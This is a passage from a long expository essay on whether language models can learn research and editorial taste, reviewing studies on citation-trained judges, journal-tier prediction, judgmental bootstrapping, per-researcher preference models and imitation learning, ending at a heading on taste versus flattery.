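A model that disagrees with the authors may still know what they would prefer but think another direction is better. Trehan and Chopra tested this by returning to the pairs where models had consistently chosen the other suggestion and asking the models which one the authors would choose. The models consistently switched to the authors' suggestion in only 7% of 157 cases and stuck to their original choice in 73%. So they mostly couldn't predict the authors' preference even when asked to.

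This isn't very surprising, because the prompts contained nothing about the authors beyond the current project. Their earlier papers, abandoned projects and remarks to colleagues might have helped. The answer key is also uncertain, since a paper's "future work" paragraph may not contain what its authors most want to do, so Trehan and Chopra call their measure alignment with the authors rather than accuracy.

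The models also shared some preferences that differed from the authors'. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' suggestion. They often moved from improving or applying a method to testing whether it worked at a larger scale or in more settings. Using several models therefore wouldn't necessarily provide several kinds of research taste.

### Training on citations

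The models in these benchmarks had no special training in what a field values. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) provided such training in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, using citations as the signal. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they formed 720,341 pairs. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, but one had fewer citations than the other, by at least eight and at least 30%.

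The model read the two papers' titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, as it does for checkable mathematics problems, but here the correct answer was the paper that had become more popular.

Training raised the accuracy of one open model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs. The gain is impressive for a fairly small model, but it put Qwen3-30B only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the strongest general model in the comparison, which scored 81.6% without this training. Tong and colleagues tested only models, so the study doesn't show how well human experts would do.

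The trained model also improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. Given pairs of conference submissions, it picked the one with the higher review score 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%. Those submissions came from the top and bottom tenths of review scores, so they were fairly easy to tell apart. The results still show that the model learned something that citations and reviewers' opinions have in common.

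Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as the reward model for a second model, which proposed research ideas. A panel of three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But the panel was asked which idea would earn more citations, and nobody carried out the research. The result is good evidence that the second model learned to propose ideas that such judges prefer, but much weaker evidence that those ideas would work.

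### Training on journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on journals' decisions. They sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers, turned published articles into short research pitches without author or journal names, and fine-tuned models to predict each article's tier from its pitch. Each field had about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples.

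The best model in each field chose the right tier at rates ranging from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, 48 senior experts and 174 junior researchers judged the same 120 pitches as the models, 30 from each tier.

| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven general models, on average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
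| Senior experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Senior experts, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0%–59.2% |

The experts hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.047 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 earlier studies of journal reviewers, which found average agreement of 0.17. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic didn't predict which experts would be accurate.

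The task favoured the model, so the 59% and 42% don't establish that a small model has better taste than a panel of professors. The model was trained on thousands of pitches labelled with their tiers, so it could learn where the boundaries between tiers lay. The experts agreed more about the order of the pitches than about the exact tiers (0.307 on a similar scale), which suggests that they differed partly over where to draw the boundaries. The vote also left out 31 pitches on which the experts tied.

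General models had the same difficulty with the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven general models never used the lowest tier. But when Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, GPT-4.1 chose the one from the higher tier 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. So general models can already rank pitches fairly well, and fine-tuning improves their judgement less than the four-tier test suggests. The experts didn't take the paired test, so it isn't clear how they would have done.

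The low scores on TASTE may partly reflect a harder test than the ones behind these paired results. Published articles from different tiers, or papers with very different numbers of citations, probably differ more in quality than TASTE's proposals, which one model wrote and other models had already screened. The answer keys for those articles and papers also combine many people's decisions, whereas each TASTE label comes from one researcher.

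Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before choosing a tier. It reached 40.3%, well below the models that learned directly from examples. They suggest that this kind of judgement is hard to put into words. But they tested only one such training method, and Tong and colleagues got good results from a model that reasoned.

### Fashion and prestige

Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of journals and the links between researchers more than the quality of the research. A model trained on citations might learn to recognise famous groups and fashionable subjects. Citations also take years to accumulate.

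Tong and colleagues tested part of this objection. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same university faculty member and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year, and another 245 pairs on very similar topics. The trained versions of their two main models still beat the untrained ones by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the models can't have been relying only on one researcher's fame or on broad differences in subject.

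These controls can't remove the effect of fashion on the citations that determine the correct answers. If a popular technique attracts citations whether or not it is useful, training rewards a model for favouring papers that use it. The same faculty member may also have had better-known co-authors on one of the two papers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some biases remain and that important papers may receive few citations at first.

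A journal's decision comes sooner than citations do and doesn't depend on how much publicity a paper gets later. Gong and colleagues removed names from the pitches, but a famous name may still have influenced the original editor. They also argue that if surface cues explained their results, general models would have used the same cues and scored above chance. I don't find this convincing, because a model may detect that a pitch has a certain kind of theory or data but be unable to link it to a tier until it is fine-tuned.

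Their test with shortened pitches is a better reply. They removed much of the theoretical framing and detail about methods, and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still assigned 49.2% of pitches to the correct tier, compared with 55.0% for the full pitches. A smaller model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had probably learned mostly the features that were removed. Gong and colleagues concede that even a model that has learned to judge the ideas themselves may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and established approaches.

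*FirstPass* (2026) describes a model trained on 3,668 multi-round peer-review dialogues. These dialogues preserve some of the argument behind a decision, which journal tiers and citation counts leave out.

### The community and its best member

As with the ratings of abstract paintings, a field's average verdict can be reliable even when its members disagree. Suppose the scores of any two reviewers correlate at $r=0.2$. The reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers is then

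$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The average of 30 reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.88, so a second group of 30 would produce a very similar average. But the correlation between one reviewer's scores and the field's average can't exceed $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45, however many reviewers contribute to that average.

Whether a model of the field can judge better than the field's best reviewer depends on what makes that reviewer exceptional. If the reviewer sees what the others see but makes fewer mistakes, the model may equal or beat them, for the same reason that the majority vote at temperature zero can.

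Suppose nine reviewers in ten dismiss a new method and the tenth correctly predicts that it will work. Papers that use the method go to minor journals and attract few early citations, so a model trained on that record learns to agree with the nine. If it takes ten years to show that the method works, the answer key will count the tenth reviewer's best judgement as an error until then. Training on later citations could correct the verdict on this method, but by then the rest of the field would also know that it works.

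## Small-sample studies: modelling one expert's decisions

A model trained on the tenth reviewer's own decisions would learn to back the new method, whatever the other nine thought of it. But one reviewer makes far fewer decisions than a whole field does. Long before language models existed, psychologists working with records of this size found that a very simple formula, fitted to an expert's decisions, often does the expert's job slightly better than the expert. Recent studies use a language model to read the material before fitting something similar. These models predict experts' choices better than chance, but so far little of that success comes from information about the particular expert.

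### A formula in the expert's place

Judgmental bootstrapping means fitting a formula to an expert's past decisions and then using the formula in the expert's place. The formula is usually a weighted sum. If $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are the facts the expert sees about a case, it predicts the judgement

$$\hat y=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_Kx_K$$

and regression picks the weights $b$ that bring the predictions closest to what the expert said. The correct answers play no part in the fitting. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a review from 1979, traces the idea to a 1923 article on judges of corn by Henry Wallace, who later became US vice-president.

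The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

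The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's predictions at 0.31. The difference was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 formulas beating the psychologist they were fitted to. The most accurate psychologist scored 0.39, and the formula fitted to that psychologist scored 0.42.

Those formulas had an advantage because they were fitted to the psychologist's ratings of the same patients they were tested on, so Goldberg also fitted formulas to some patients and tested them on the rest. The formula beat the psychologist 86% of the time when fitted to half the patients, and 72% of the time when fitted to 86 patients. In one group of 200 patients, formulas fitted to only 33 of them won 62% of the time.

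Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three bank loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, and their formulas 72%. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had a few extreme values, 72% of the formulas outperformed their loan officers. In a meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), Kaufmann and Wittmann found that the formulas beat the judges on average, and found no clear evidence that it mattered whether the judge was a novice or an expert.

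### Where the improvement comes from

People who see the same case twice may rate it differently because they are bored or tired, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. On the other hand, an expert may notice real patterns that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg used an equation that separates these two effects:

$$r_m-r_a=G\,R_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_m$ is the formula's accuracy and $r_a$ is the expert's. $R_s$ is the correlation between the formula and the expert's ratings, $R_e$ is the correlation between the best possible weighted sum and the diagnoses, and $G$ is the correlation between the formula and that best sum. $C$ is positive when the expert's departures from the formula tend to be right.

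For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08, which makes the first term 0.07 and the second 0.05. So the formula gained 0.07 by dropping the psychologist's departures from it, and lost 0.05 because some of those departures were good. The 0.07 gain has the same source as the low-temperature model's advantage over an editor who acts against her settled preference one time in ten.

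Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better still, at 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average lowered the figure to 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

### How much of the expert is in the formula

Goldberg's comparison measures the quality of judgements by their diagnostic accuracy. Goldberg also cites a finding from the previous ten years of research that is more relevant to reproducing a particular psychologist. For many kinds of clinical decision, such formulas predict a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own consistency allows. That is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the formula predicts a judge better than a model of psychologists in general would.

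Dawes and a colleague approached the question by measuring accuracy. They kept the facts in each formula and the direction of each fact's effect, but replaced the expert's weights with random ones, ten thousand times for each task. They also tried equal weights. The table shows average correlations with the correct answer.

| Task | Judges | Judges' own formulas | Random weights | Equal weights |
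|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every task. A formula can therefore outperform an expert without containing anything specific to that expert, as long as it uses the right facts and gives each weight the correct sign.

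Dawes thinks the skill of experts lies in picking out and assessing the relevant features, rather than in combining them into an overall judgement. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and gave each an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

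Weights matter so little because different weighted sums usually rank options the same way. Suppose one editor cares twice as much about originality as about clarity, and another cares twice as much about clarity. If the two qualities vary independently and equally, the editors' scores for articles correlate at 0.8. When two scores correlate at $\rho$ and have the usual bell-shaped distribution, they rank a fraction $1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of pairs in the same order, which here is about 80%. A formula that weighted the two qualities equally, using no information about either editor, would match each editor's choice in about 90% of pairs.

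### A fact that should override the rule

Suppose a publisher fits a formula to the magazine editor's decisions about opening anecdotes, using each one's length, humour and relevance to the subject. She usually keeps short, funny, relevant ones. A new article opens with such an anecdote, and its writer has just admitted to making it up. Any competent editor would cut it, but the formula would keep it because none of its variables records whether a story is true.

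Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema although he has just broken his leg. Adding a variable for truth wouldn't help much, since the archive might contain only one article in 500 with an invented anecdote, or none. The failure also barely lowers average accuracy. The formula could be right about the other 499 articles and still be unusable at a magazine that cares about its reputation. Dawes reports that a hospital stopped using one of Goldberg's diagnostic formulas because it made obvious errors, although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of a psychologist who could match it.

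A language model might do better here, because it can read that the anecdote is invented and its training probably covered why that matters. It could also score a manuscript's qualities, which somebody would otherwise have to do by hand before a formula could use those scores.

### Seven quantum researchers

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that divides the work in this way. They built it to predict which of two research proposals a particular researcher would prefer. A language model produced the proposals by rewriting published papers on quantum algorithms as plans, turning their results into aims.

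The system first uses GPT-5.5 to score each proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for every researcher. During development, a "teacher" model was also given information about what happened later, including the finished work and citations. It used this to rewrite the scoring guide and add notes on common mistakes, without changing GPT-5.5's weights. One revision reserved the top novelty score for new basic techniques and gave two points to new combinations of known ones. Fan and colleagues kept a revision only if it revealed no later facts and improved the scoring of proposals held back for checking.

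Next comes a population formula, which turns differences in these scores into a preference. The "population" isn't a group of researchers. It is the majority vote of three language models that also had hindsight. The last stage adjusts the population formula to one researcher, $u$, using that researcher's own choices. The full formula for proposals $A$ and $B$ is

$$U_u(A,B)=\sum_k (w_k+\Delta w_{u,k})\big(s_k(A)-s_k(B)\big)+\sum_r \alpha_r\big(a_r(A)-a_r(B)\big)$$

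where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, $w_k$ its population weight and $\Delta w_{u,k}$ the personal adjustment. Each $a_r$ shows whether a conditional rule applies to a proposal, and $\alpha_r$ is the rule's strength. If $U_u$ is positive, the system predicts that the researcher prefers $A$.

As an invented example, suppose the population formula gives novelty a weight of 1 and generality a weight of 0.4. Proposal $A$ is one point ahead of $B$ on novelty and two points behind on generality, so its overall lead is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the predicted choice is $A$. For a researcher whose own weight on generality is 0.6, the lead becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the predicted choice is $B$.

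Conditional rules handle preferences that depend on circumstances, such as liking novelty only when the proposal also promises a proof. A language model suggests a rule based on the choices that the personal weights still predict wrongly. With 15 comparisons to learn from, the system accepts the rule only if it applies to at least five of them, corrects at least one prediction and makes no correct prediction wrong. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into one odd choice, but it also prevents the system from learning a personal rule for a broken-leg case, which is rare by definition.

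Seven researchers each compared 25 pairs of proposals in one sitting, 15 for learning and 10 for testing, and stated their confidence in each choice. A prediction counted as correct only if the system picked the researcher's choice in both orders of the pair. Choices made with 100% confidence had full weight, those made with 75% had half, and those made with 50% had none.

The complete system scored 0.693. GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 when given the 15 comparisons in its prompt, and 0.481 when it first wrote a profile of the researcher. Three methods that learn a numerical model of the user's preferences scored between 0.595 and 0.642.

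### The small individual gain

The large lead over prompting came almost entirely from the population formula. Fan and colleagues also tested the system one stage at a time, on the real researchers and on two sets of 50 simulated ones. They derived one simulated set from the publication records of prominent quantum researchers and built the other by varying how much each person cares about each criterion.

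| Version | Seven researchers | Simulated from publications | Simulated from criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population formula only | 0.680 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
| With personal weights | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.606 |
| With personal weights and rules | 0.693 | 0.588 | 0.593 |
| Personal fitting from a random starting formula | 0.670 | 0.540 | 0.581 |

The system scored 0.680 before it had seen any of the seven researchers' choices. Personal weights made no difference and rules added 0.014, for an individual gain of 0.013. The test contained 70 comparisons, so if they counted equally, each would be worth 0.014 and the whole individual gain would amount to about one comparison.

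The last row seems odd at first, because a version with the original scoring guide and random population weights still reached 0.670 after personal fitting. Perhaps fitting to the 15 choices supplied most of the information already in the population formula. Or the six criteria may be so informative that many sets of weights do well, as in Dawes's tables. The random formula's score before any fitting would distinguish these explanations, but Fan and colleagues don't report it.

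Three existing AI judges, each personalised in the same way, produced results ranging from 0.583 to 0.667. The choice of starting judge therefore mattered much more than the personal information did.

Personal feedback looked more useful with GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, than with GPT-5.5. The score was 0.538 with no feedback and 0.535 after five comparisons. It then rose to 0.580 after ten and 0.648 after thirteen, dropped to 0.599 after the fourteenth, and ended at 0.613. The overall rise amounts to about five test comparisons. One extra example is very unlikely to have made the system so much worse at understanding seven people, so much of the movement is probably noise. Even with all fifteen comparisons, the weaker model scored lower than GPT-5.5 did with none.

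Fan and colleagues support their case for individual taste with two researchers who judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five of them. A single formula can't be right about both people when they disagree, but the complete system was right about both on three of those five pairs. Correct predictions rose from four to eight out of ten for one researcher and fell from seven to six for the other. Together, the two gained three correct predictions, while the whole group of seven gained about one in total, so the other five probably lost a little overall.

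### Whether the scoring was fair to prompting

The formula always gives the same answer in both orders, because swapping $A$ and $B$ only reverses the sign of $U_u$. A model that reads both proposals in one prompt may change its answer with the order, as models often did in Trehan and Chopra's test of research directions. Requiring the right answer in both orders therefore penalises prompting for a weakness unrelated to taste. Random guessing again scores only 25%, so 0.479 doesn't mean prompting did worse than chance.

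Fan and colleagues don't report how often the prompted model changed its answer. If it did so on a fraction $c$ of the pairs, giving half marks for those pairs would add $c/2$ to its score. To match the population formula, it would need to have changed its answer on about 40% of pairs. In Trehan and Chopra's test, half marks raised the models' scores by around ten points, and a similar increase here would close about half the gap.

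The prompts also contained only the abstracts of the example proposals, although the model received the test proposals in full. Prompting did much better with a different model. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the researcher's profile and made the predictions, prompting scored 0.634, compared with 0.664 for the complete system using the same model, a difference of about two comparisons.

In a second trial, 20 researchers from several fields browsed proposals, some chosen by the system and some by prompting, without being told which were which. When the two methods had picked different proposals and the researchers showed more interest in one, they favoured the system's choice 68% of the time. This is better evidence that the system is useful. But the trial again compared the system with prompting, not with the population formula, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from learning about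 each researcher.

### Raters who choose between chatbot answers

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies. They chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless in the other, or rated the replies equal. Each task had 21 annotators, who made 100 judgements each. For each annotator, the researchers drew one to eight examples from 40 of these judgements, put them in a prompt, and had a model predict the other 60.

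Averaged over four models and all the prompt types tested, the predictions were right 48.0% of the time for harmlessness and 51.0% for helpfulness. Without any examples, the models scored 45.2% and 49.6%. A crude rule, always predicting each annotator's most frequent answer, did about as well. It was 1.9 points better than the models on harmlessness and 4.2 points worse on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

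These averages include some poor prompts. The prompt that He and colleagues recommend, which includes eight examples and the annotator's spoken explanations, reached 58.1% and 55.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is eight or nine points above the crude rule, but they chose this prompt after seeing the results and didn't test it directly against the rule.

He and colleagues' best evidence of individual taste comes from swapping one annotator's example judgements for another's. Predictions were more accurate when based on the annotator's own judgements, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. The models also departed from the majority's answer more often on the items where that annotator did. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted the annotator's exact answer about 36% of the time, slightly above the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers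 at random. He and colleagues emphasise this result more, comparing it with predicting the majority's answer, which would always be wrong in these cases.

The spoken explanations improved the predictions most. Annotators recorded them while watching a replay of their own work, which took about five minutes per item, compared with one minute for the judgement. Records of mouse movements and clicks took no extra work to collect but tended to make the predictions worse. These results are encouraging for the magazine editor, because the margin notes she wrote as she worked are already explanations of a sort.

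Annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues were harder to predict in both tasks. This matches the results for people with extreme personalities and suggests that an exceptional judge may also be hard to copy. However, the models in this study are old, and nobody asked the annotators to repeat their judgements, so some who seemed unusual may only have been inconsistent.

### Individual taste in pictures

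Work on picture ratings shows that a person's answering habits can easily be mistaken for taste. In *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026) used two large collections of rated photographs and one of paintings. They subtracted each picture's average rating from each rater's score for it, then tried to predict the difference.

A rater's average departure on other pictures explained 18% to 31% of the variation. For new raters, the recorded profile, which included age, gender and details such as education or experience of art, explained none of it. Predictions from the full profile were slightly worse than predicting the same departure for everyone.

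A person's past ratings are clearly more useful than a description of the person. But a rater's average departure from other people's ratings is a single number. It can show that someone rates every picture two points lower than others do, which helps predict that person's ratings but not which of two pictures they would prefer. An annotator's most frequent answer has the same limitation.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad also gave Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, a short card describing each rater and asked it to rate the pictures as that person. In the two photograph collections, the model gave between 42% and 53% of the pictures the same score for every rater. After the researchers corrected both sets of predictions for how the model used the scale, a prompt with no card predicted the average rating of photographs better than the cards did. The cards did better for paintings,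 but the two prompts used for paintings also differed in other ways.

In one collection of photographs, the model's comments indicated the imagined rater's experience of photography fairly well, but its ratings reversed the real difference between experienced and inexperienced raters. A stronger model might do better. These settings also recorded only the model's most likely score, so a card that slightly shifted its probabilities would have appeared to have no effect.

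### Too little taste or too few examples

The result for the seven quantum researchers may mean that individual taste adds little once a model can recognise good proposals, or that 15 comparisons are too few to detect that taste.

The population formula did well, which supports the view that individual taste adds little to a model's overall score. The editors who weighted originality and clarity differently also support it, because a model could ignore these real differences in taste and still be right most of the time. Dawes's random weights are further evidence for this view. But a publisher who wants a model of this editor, rather than of editors in general, most needs it to predict the one choice in ten where she differs.

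Because a researcher's own weights would change only one choice in ten, 15 comparisons would on average reveal only one or two departures from the population's weights. If the researcher also chose carelessly one time in ten, the record would contain about as many lapses as real departures, and nothing in it would distinguish them. Dawes gives a rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they predict better than equal weights, or 90 to 120 cases for six criteria. The rule comes from predicting outcomes, and a system that starts from good population weights may need fewer cases, but 15 is far below that range.

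The simulated researchers provide a more direct check. In the set built from the criteria, Fan and colleagues made the people differ in how much they care about each criterion, so personal weights should be the ideal tool. The population formula scored only 0.592, which left plenty of room for improvement, but fifteen comparisons per person raised the score by just 0.014. For the researchers simulated from publication records, personal weights and rules together added 0.051, over 500 test comparisons. Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones, but these results show that the system can miss most of a difference that is known to exist.

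The test on real researchers was also too small to rule out a useful gain. Suppose personalising the formula corrects 10% of its predictions and makes another 5% wrong, a true gain of five percentage points. With 70 comparisons, the standard error of that gain is about 4.6 points. Making the gain twice its standard error would take about 240 comparisons, or more if the seven researchers differ in how much they benefit.

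The evidence slightly favours too few examples, rather than too little individual taste to learn, as the explanation. The two researchers who disagreed on half of their shared pairs could have very different tastes, or could be answering hard questions almost at random. When women in Vienna rated abstract paintings twice, most of their stable taste was individual rather than shared, but no similar measurement exists for research proposals. More examples may not be enough either. A study by He and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after about four examples in a prompt, much as imitations of a writer's style stopped improving after about five.

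The magazine editor's archive would allow a much better test. With 500 decisions, her publisher could fit a model to 450, use it to predict the other 50, and repeat the process with a different 50 each time until it had predicted every decision once. If she also marked 50 of the old manuscripts again without looking at her original marks, the publisher could estimate how much of her disagreement with other editors comes from her taste and how much from hurried marking.

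## Trials and case reports: what a person's feedback adds to copying their work

Even a good archive covers only the choices an editor happened to face, and most experts leave something less informative, such as published books. Feedback could fill some of the gaps, because an expert can correct or rate work she would never have produced herself. Recent trials suggest that such feedback improves models, but in the largest trial with real people, most of the improvement came from preferences that many participants shared.

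### What finished work leaves out

Suppose the publisher had only the printed magazine and none of the marked manuscripts. The magazine contains only the articles the editor accepted, in their final form. A model trained on it could learn that these articles open briskly, but not whether she cuts slow openings or never receives any. It also couldn't learn her reasons from the printed text alone. She may have kept a dull paragraph because a lawyer insisted on it. If nobody ever sent her an article in the second person, the model would have no direct evidence of what she would do with one.

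The marked manuscripts are much better evidence, because they show what she rejected alongside what she kept, sometimes with a note explaining why. They still omit the alternatives she considered but didn't write down.

A model can imitate someone's records accurately and still be useless if those records don't include the kind of work it is asked to do. Willison (2023), in *8th November 2023*, describes how Ross Lazerowitz spent $83.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140,000 of his own messages from Slack, a workplace chat program. When he asked the model for a 500-word blog post, it replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning." People often promise on Slack to write things, but they usually write them elsewhere.

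Gwern (2025), in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, proposes two ways to collect information that finished work omits. In one, the model interviews the writer, asking the questions likely to be most informative. In the other, a model suggests edits to a good text, which usually make it sound like a chatbot, and the writer uses those suggestions as "anti-examples" of what to avoid. With one very short story, Gwern found that reversing the suggestions improved them, especially if the model first worked out why they were bad. This is one writer's experience and not a controlled test, but recording rejections this way takes little effort.

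### How small departures add up

Imitation learning means training a system to act as an expert does, using records of the expert's actions. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions while editing an article, with a 1% chance at each step of departing from what the editor would do. The chance that it never departs is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

The model therefore departs from the editor's choices at least once in nearly two articles out of three. Some departures, such as a misplaced comma, do little harm. But if the model cuts an anecdote that the last paragraph refers to, it is then editing an article the editor would never have produced, and her archive doesn't show how she would repair it.

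The number of mistakes depends on whether the model can recover. If it returns to the editor's path immediately after each departure, it makes one mistake per 100 decisions on average. If every decision after the first departure is also wrong, it averages about 37 mistakes over 100 decisions and about 114 over 200. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites the general result that a copy with an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the expert's own situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps.

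Their remedy is a procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert does the task, and a model learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The model tries the task itself.
3. The expert goes through the situations the model got into and records the right action for each.
4. The developer adds these corrections to all the earlier examples, retrains the model and returns to step 2.

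Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a floating track. When a model only copied a human driver, extra laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of getting back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A model that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because its training data had no examples of escaping from that position. DAgger added these positions to the training data, and the model learned to get free.

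The benefit was much smaller in a third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. Copying was 83.6% accurate and DAgger 85.5%. Each prediction depended mainly on the image of that letter and only slightly on the previous guess, so one mistake hardly affected the next prediction. Copy-editing is probably more like reading handwriting, because correcting one sentence rarely changes what the next one needs. The editor's corrections to the model's own attempts should help more with reshaping an article, which is more like driving.

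### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that theorists had exaggerated the disadvantage of plain copying. They study a copy trained with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the copy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

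$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward the task can give and $|\Pi|$ is the number of strategies the model can choose from. If there are a million possible strategies, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, then 1,400 demonstrations limit the shortfall to 0.1, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

This result differs from the 37% calculation because that calculation assumes the error rate stays at 1% however long the task is. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from. Under the theorem's conditions, the chance of any departure during the whole task depends on the number of demonstrations, so the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of consulting the expert, including DAgger, can improve on this for every problem of this type.

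The main condition is that the model can represent the expert's strategy exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using a neural network as the expert and giving the copy the same architecture. The publisher has no such guarantee. If the editor kept a paragraph because of a phone call with the writer, a model that reads only the manuscript can't represent her rule. When the model can't match the expert, the damage can again grow with the length of the task. The linear models that Ross and colleagues used may have been too simple to match their experts, which would help explain why plain copying did so badly.

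An inconsistent expert is also harder to copy. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the upper limit on how far the copy falls short of an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. Halving that limit can take four times as many demonstrations if the expert's choices vary at random.

Foster and colleagues construct several problems in which consulting the expert does help. In one, the expert's behaviour in a particular situation would immediately reveal which of two strategies the expert follows, but the expert never enters that situation. Neither an archive nor ordinary DAgger leads the learner there, but a learner that deliberately seeks it out can identify the strategy very quickly. Foster and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it suggests a good use for an editor's limited time. Suppose her archive is equally consistent with her cutting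 long anecdotes and with her cutting irrelevant ones. The publisher could write one article with a long, relevant anecdote and another with a short, irrelevant one. It might learn more from her decisions on those two than from her next fifty ordinary decisions.

### Tuning to one person and tuning to the group

The best trial of feedback from real people, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compares a personalised model with one trained on everybody's preferences. It started from an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people had rated chatbot replies, about 46 each on average. Two years later, 530 of those people, from 52 countries, returned to test models trained on the data.

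Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an untuned model, the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B
- a pooled model, which was the same Llama fine-tuned on all the ratings together
- a personalised model, which Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned while also learning a short code for each person (the code goes in front of that person's prompts, like ten extra words that only the model can read)
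- a prompted model, which received either the participant's demographics or a written summary of their preferences

Participants discussed four subjects, including a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. They chose a favourite after the first reply, continued all four conversations, then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating compared with the untuned model |
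|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The personalised model scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model, which is the natural population baseline. Pooled ratings therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. The 1.5-point difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each model first was not. Among participants who chose one of these two models after the first reply, about 53% chose the personalised one.

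Nobody talked to a model carrying another participant's code, so some of the 1.5-point gain could come from having any code at all, rather than the participant's own. On the other hand, the gain might have been larger with more than 46 ratings, or with ratings less than two years old. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised. People who ask about different subjects tend to want different answers, so a model can learn some of their preferences from their questions.

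Prompting did poorly, but it could work considerably better with a stronger model. The prompted models were small by current standards and wrote shorter replies, which explained much of their disadvantage.

### Taste or flattery

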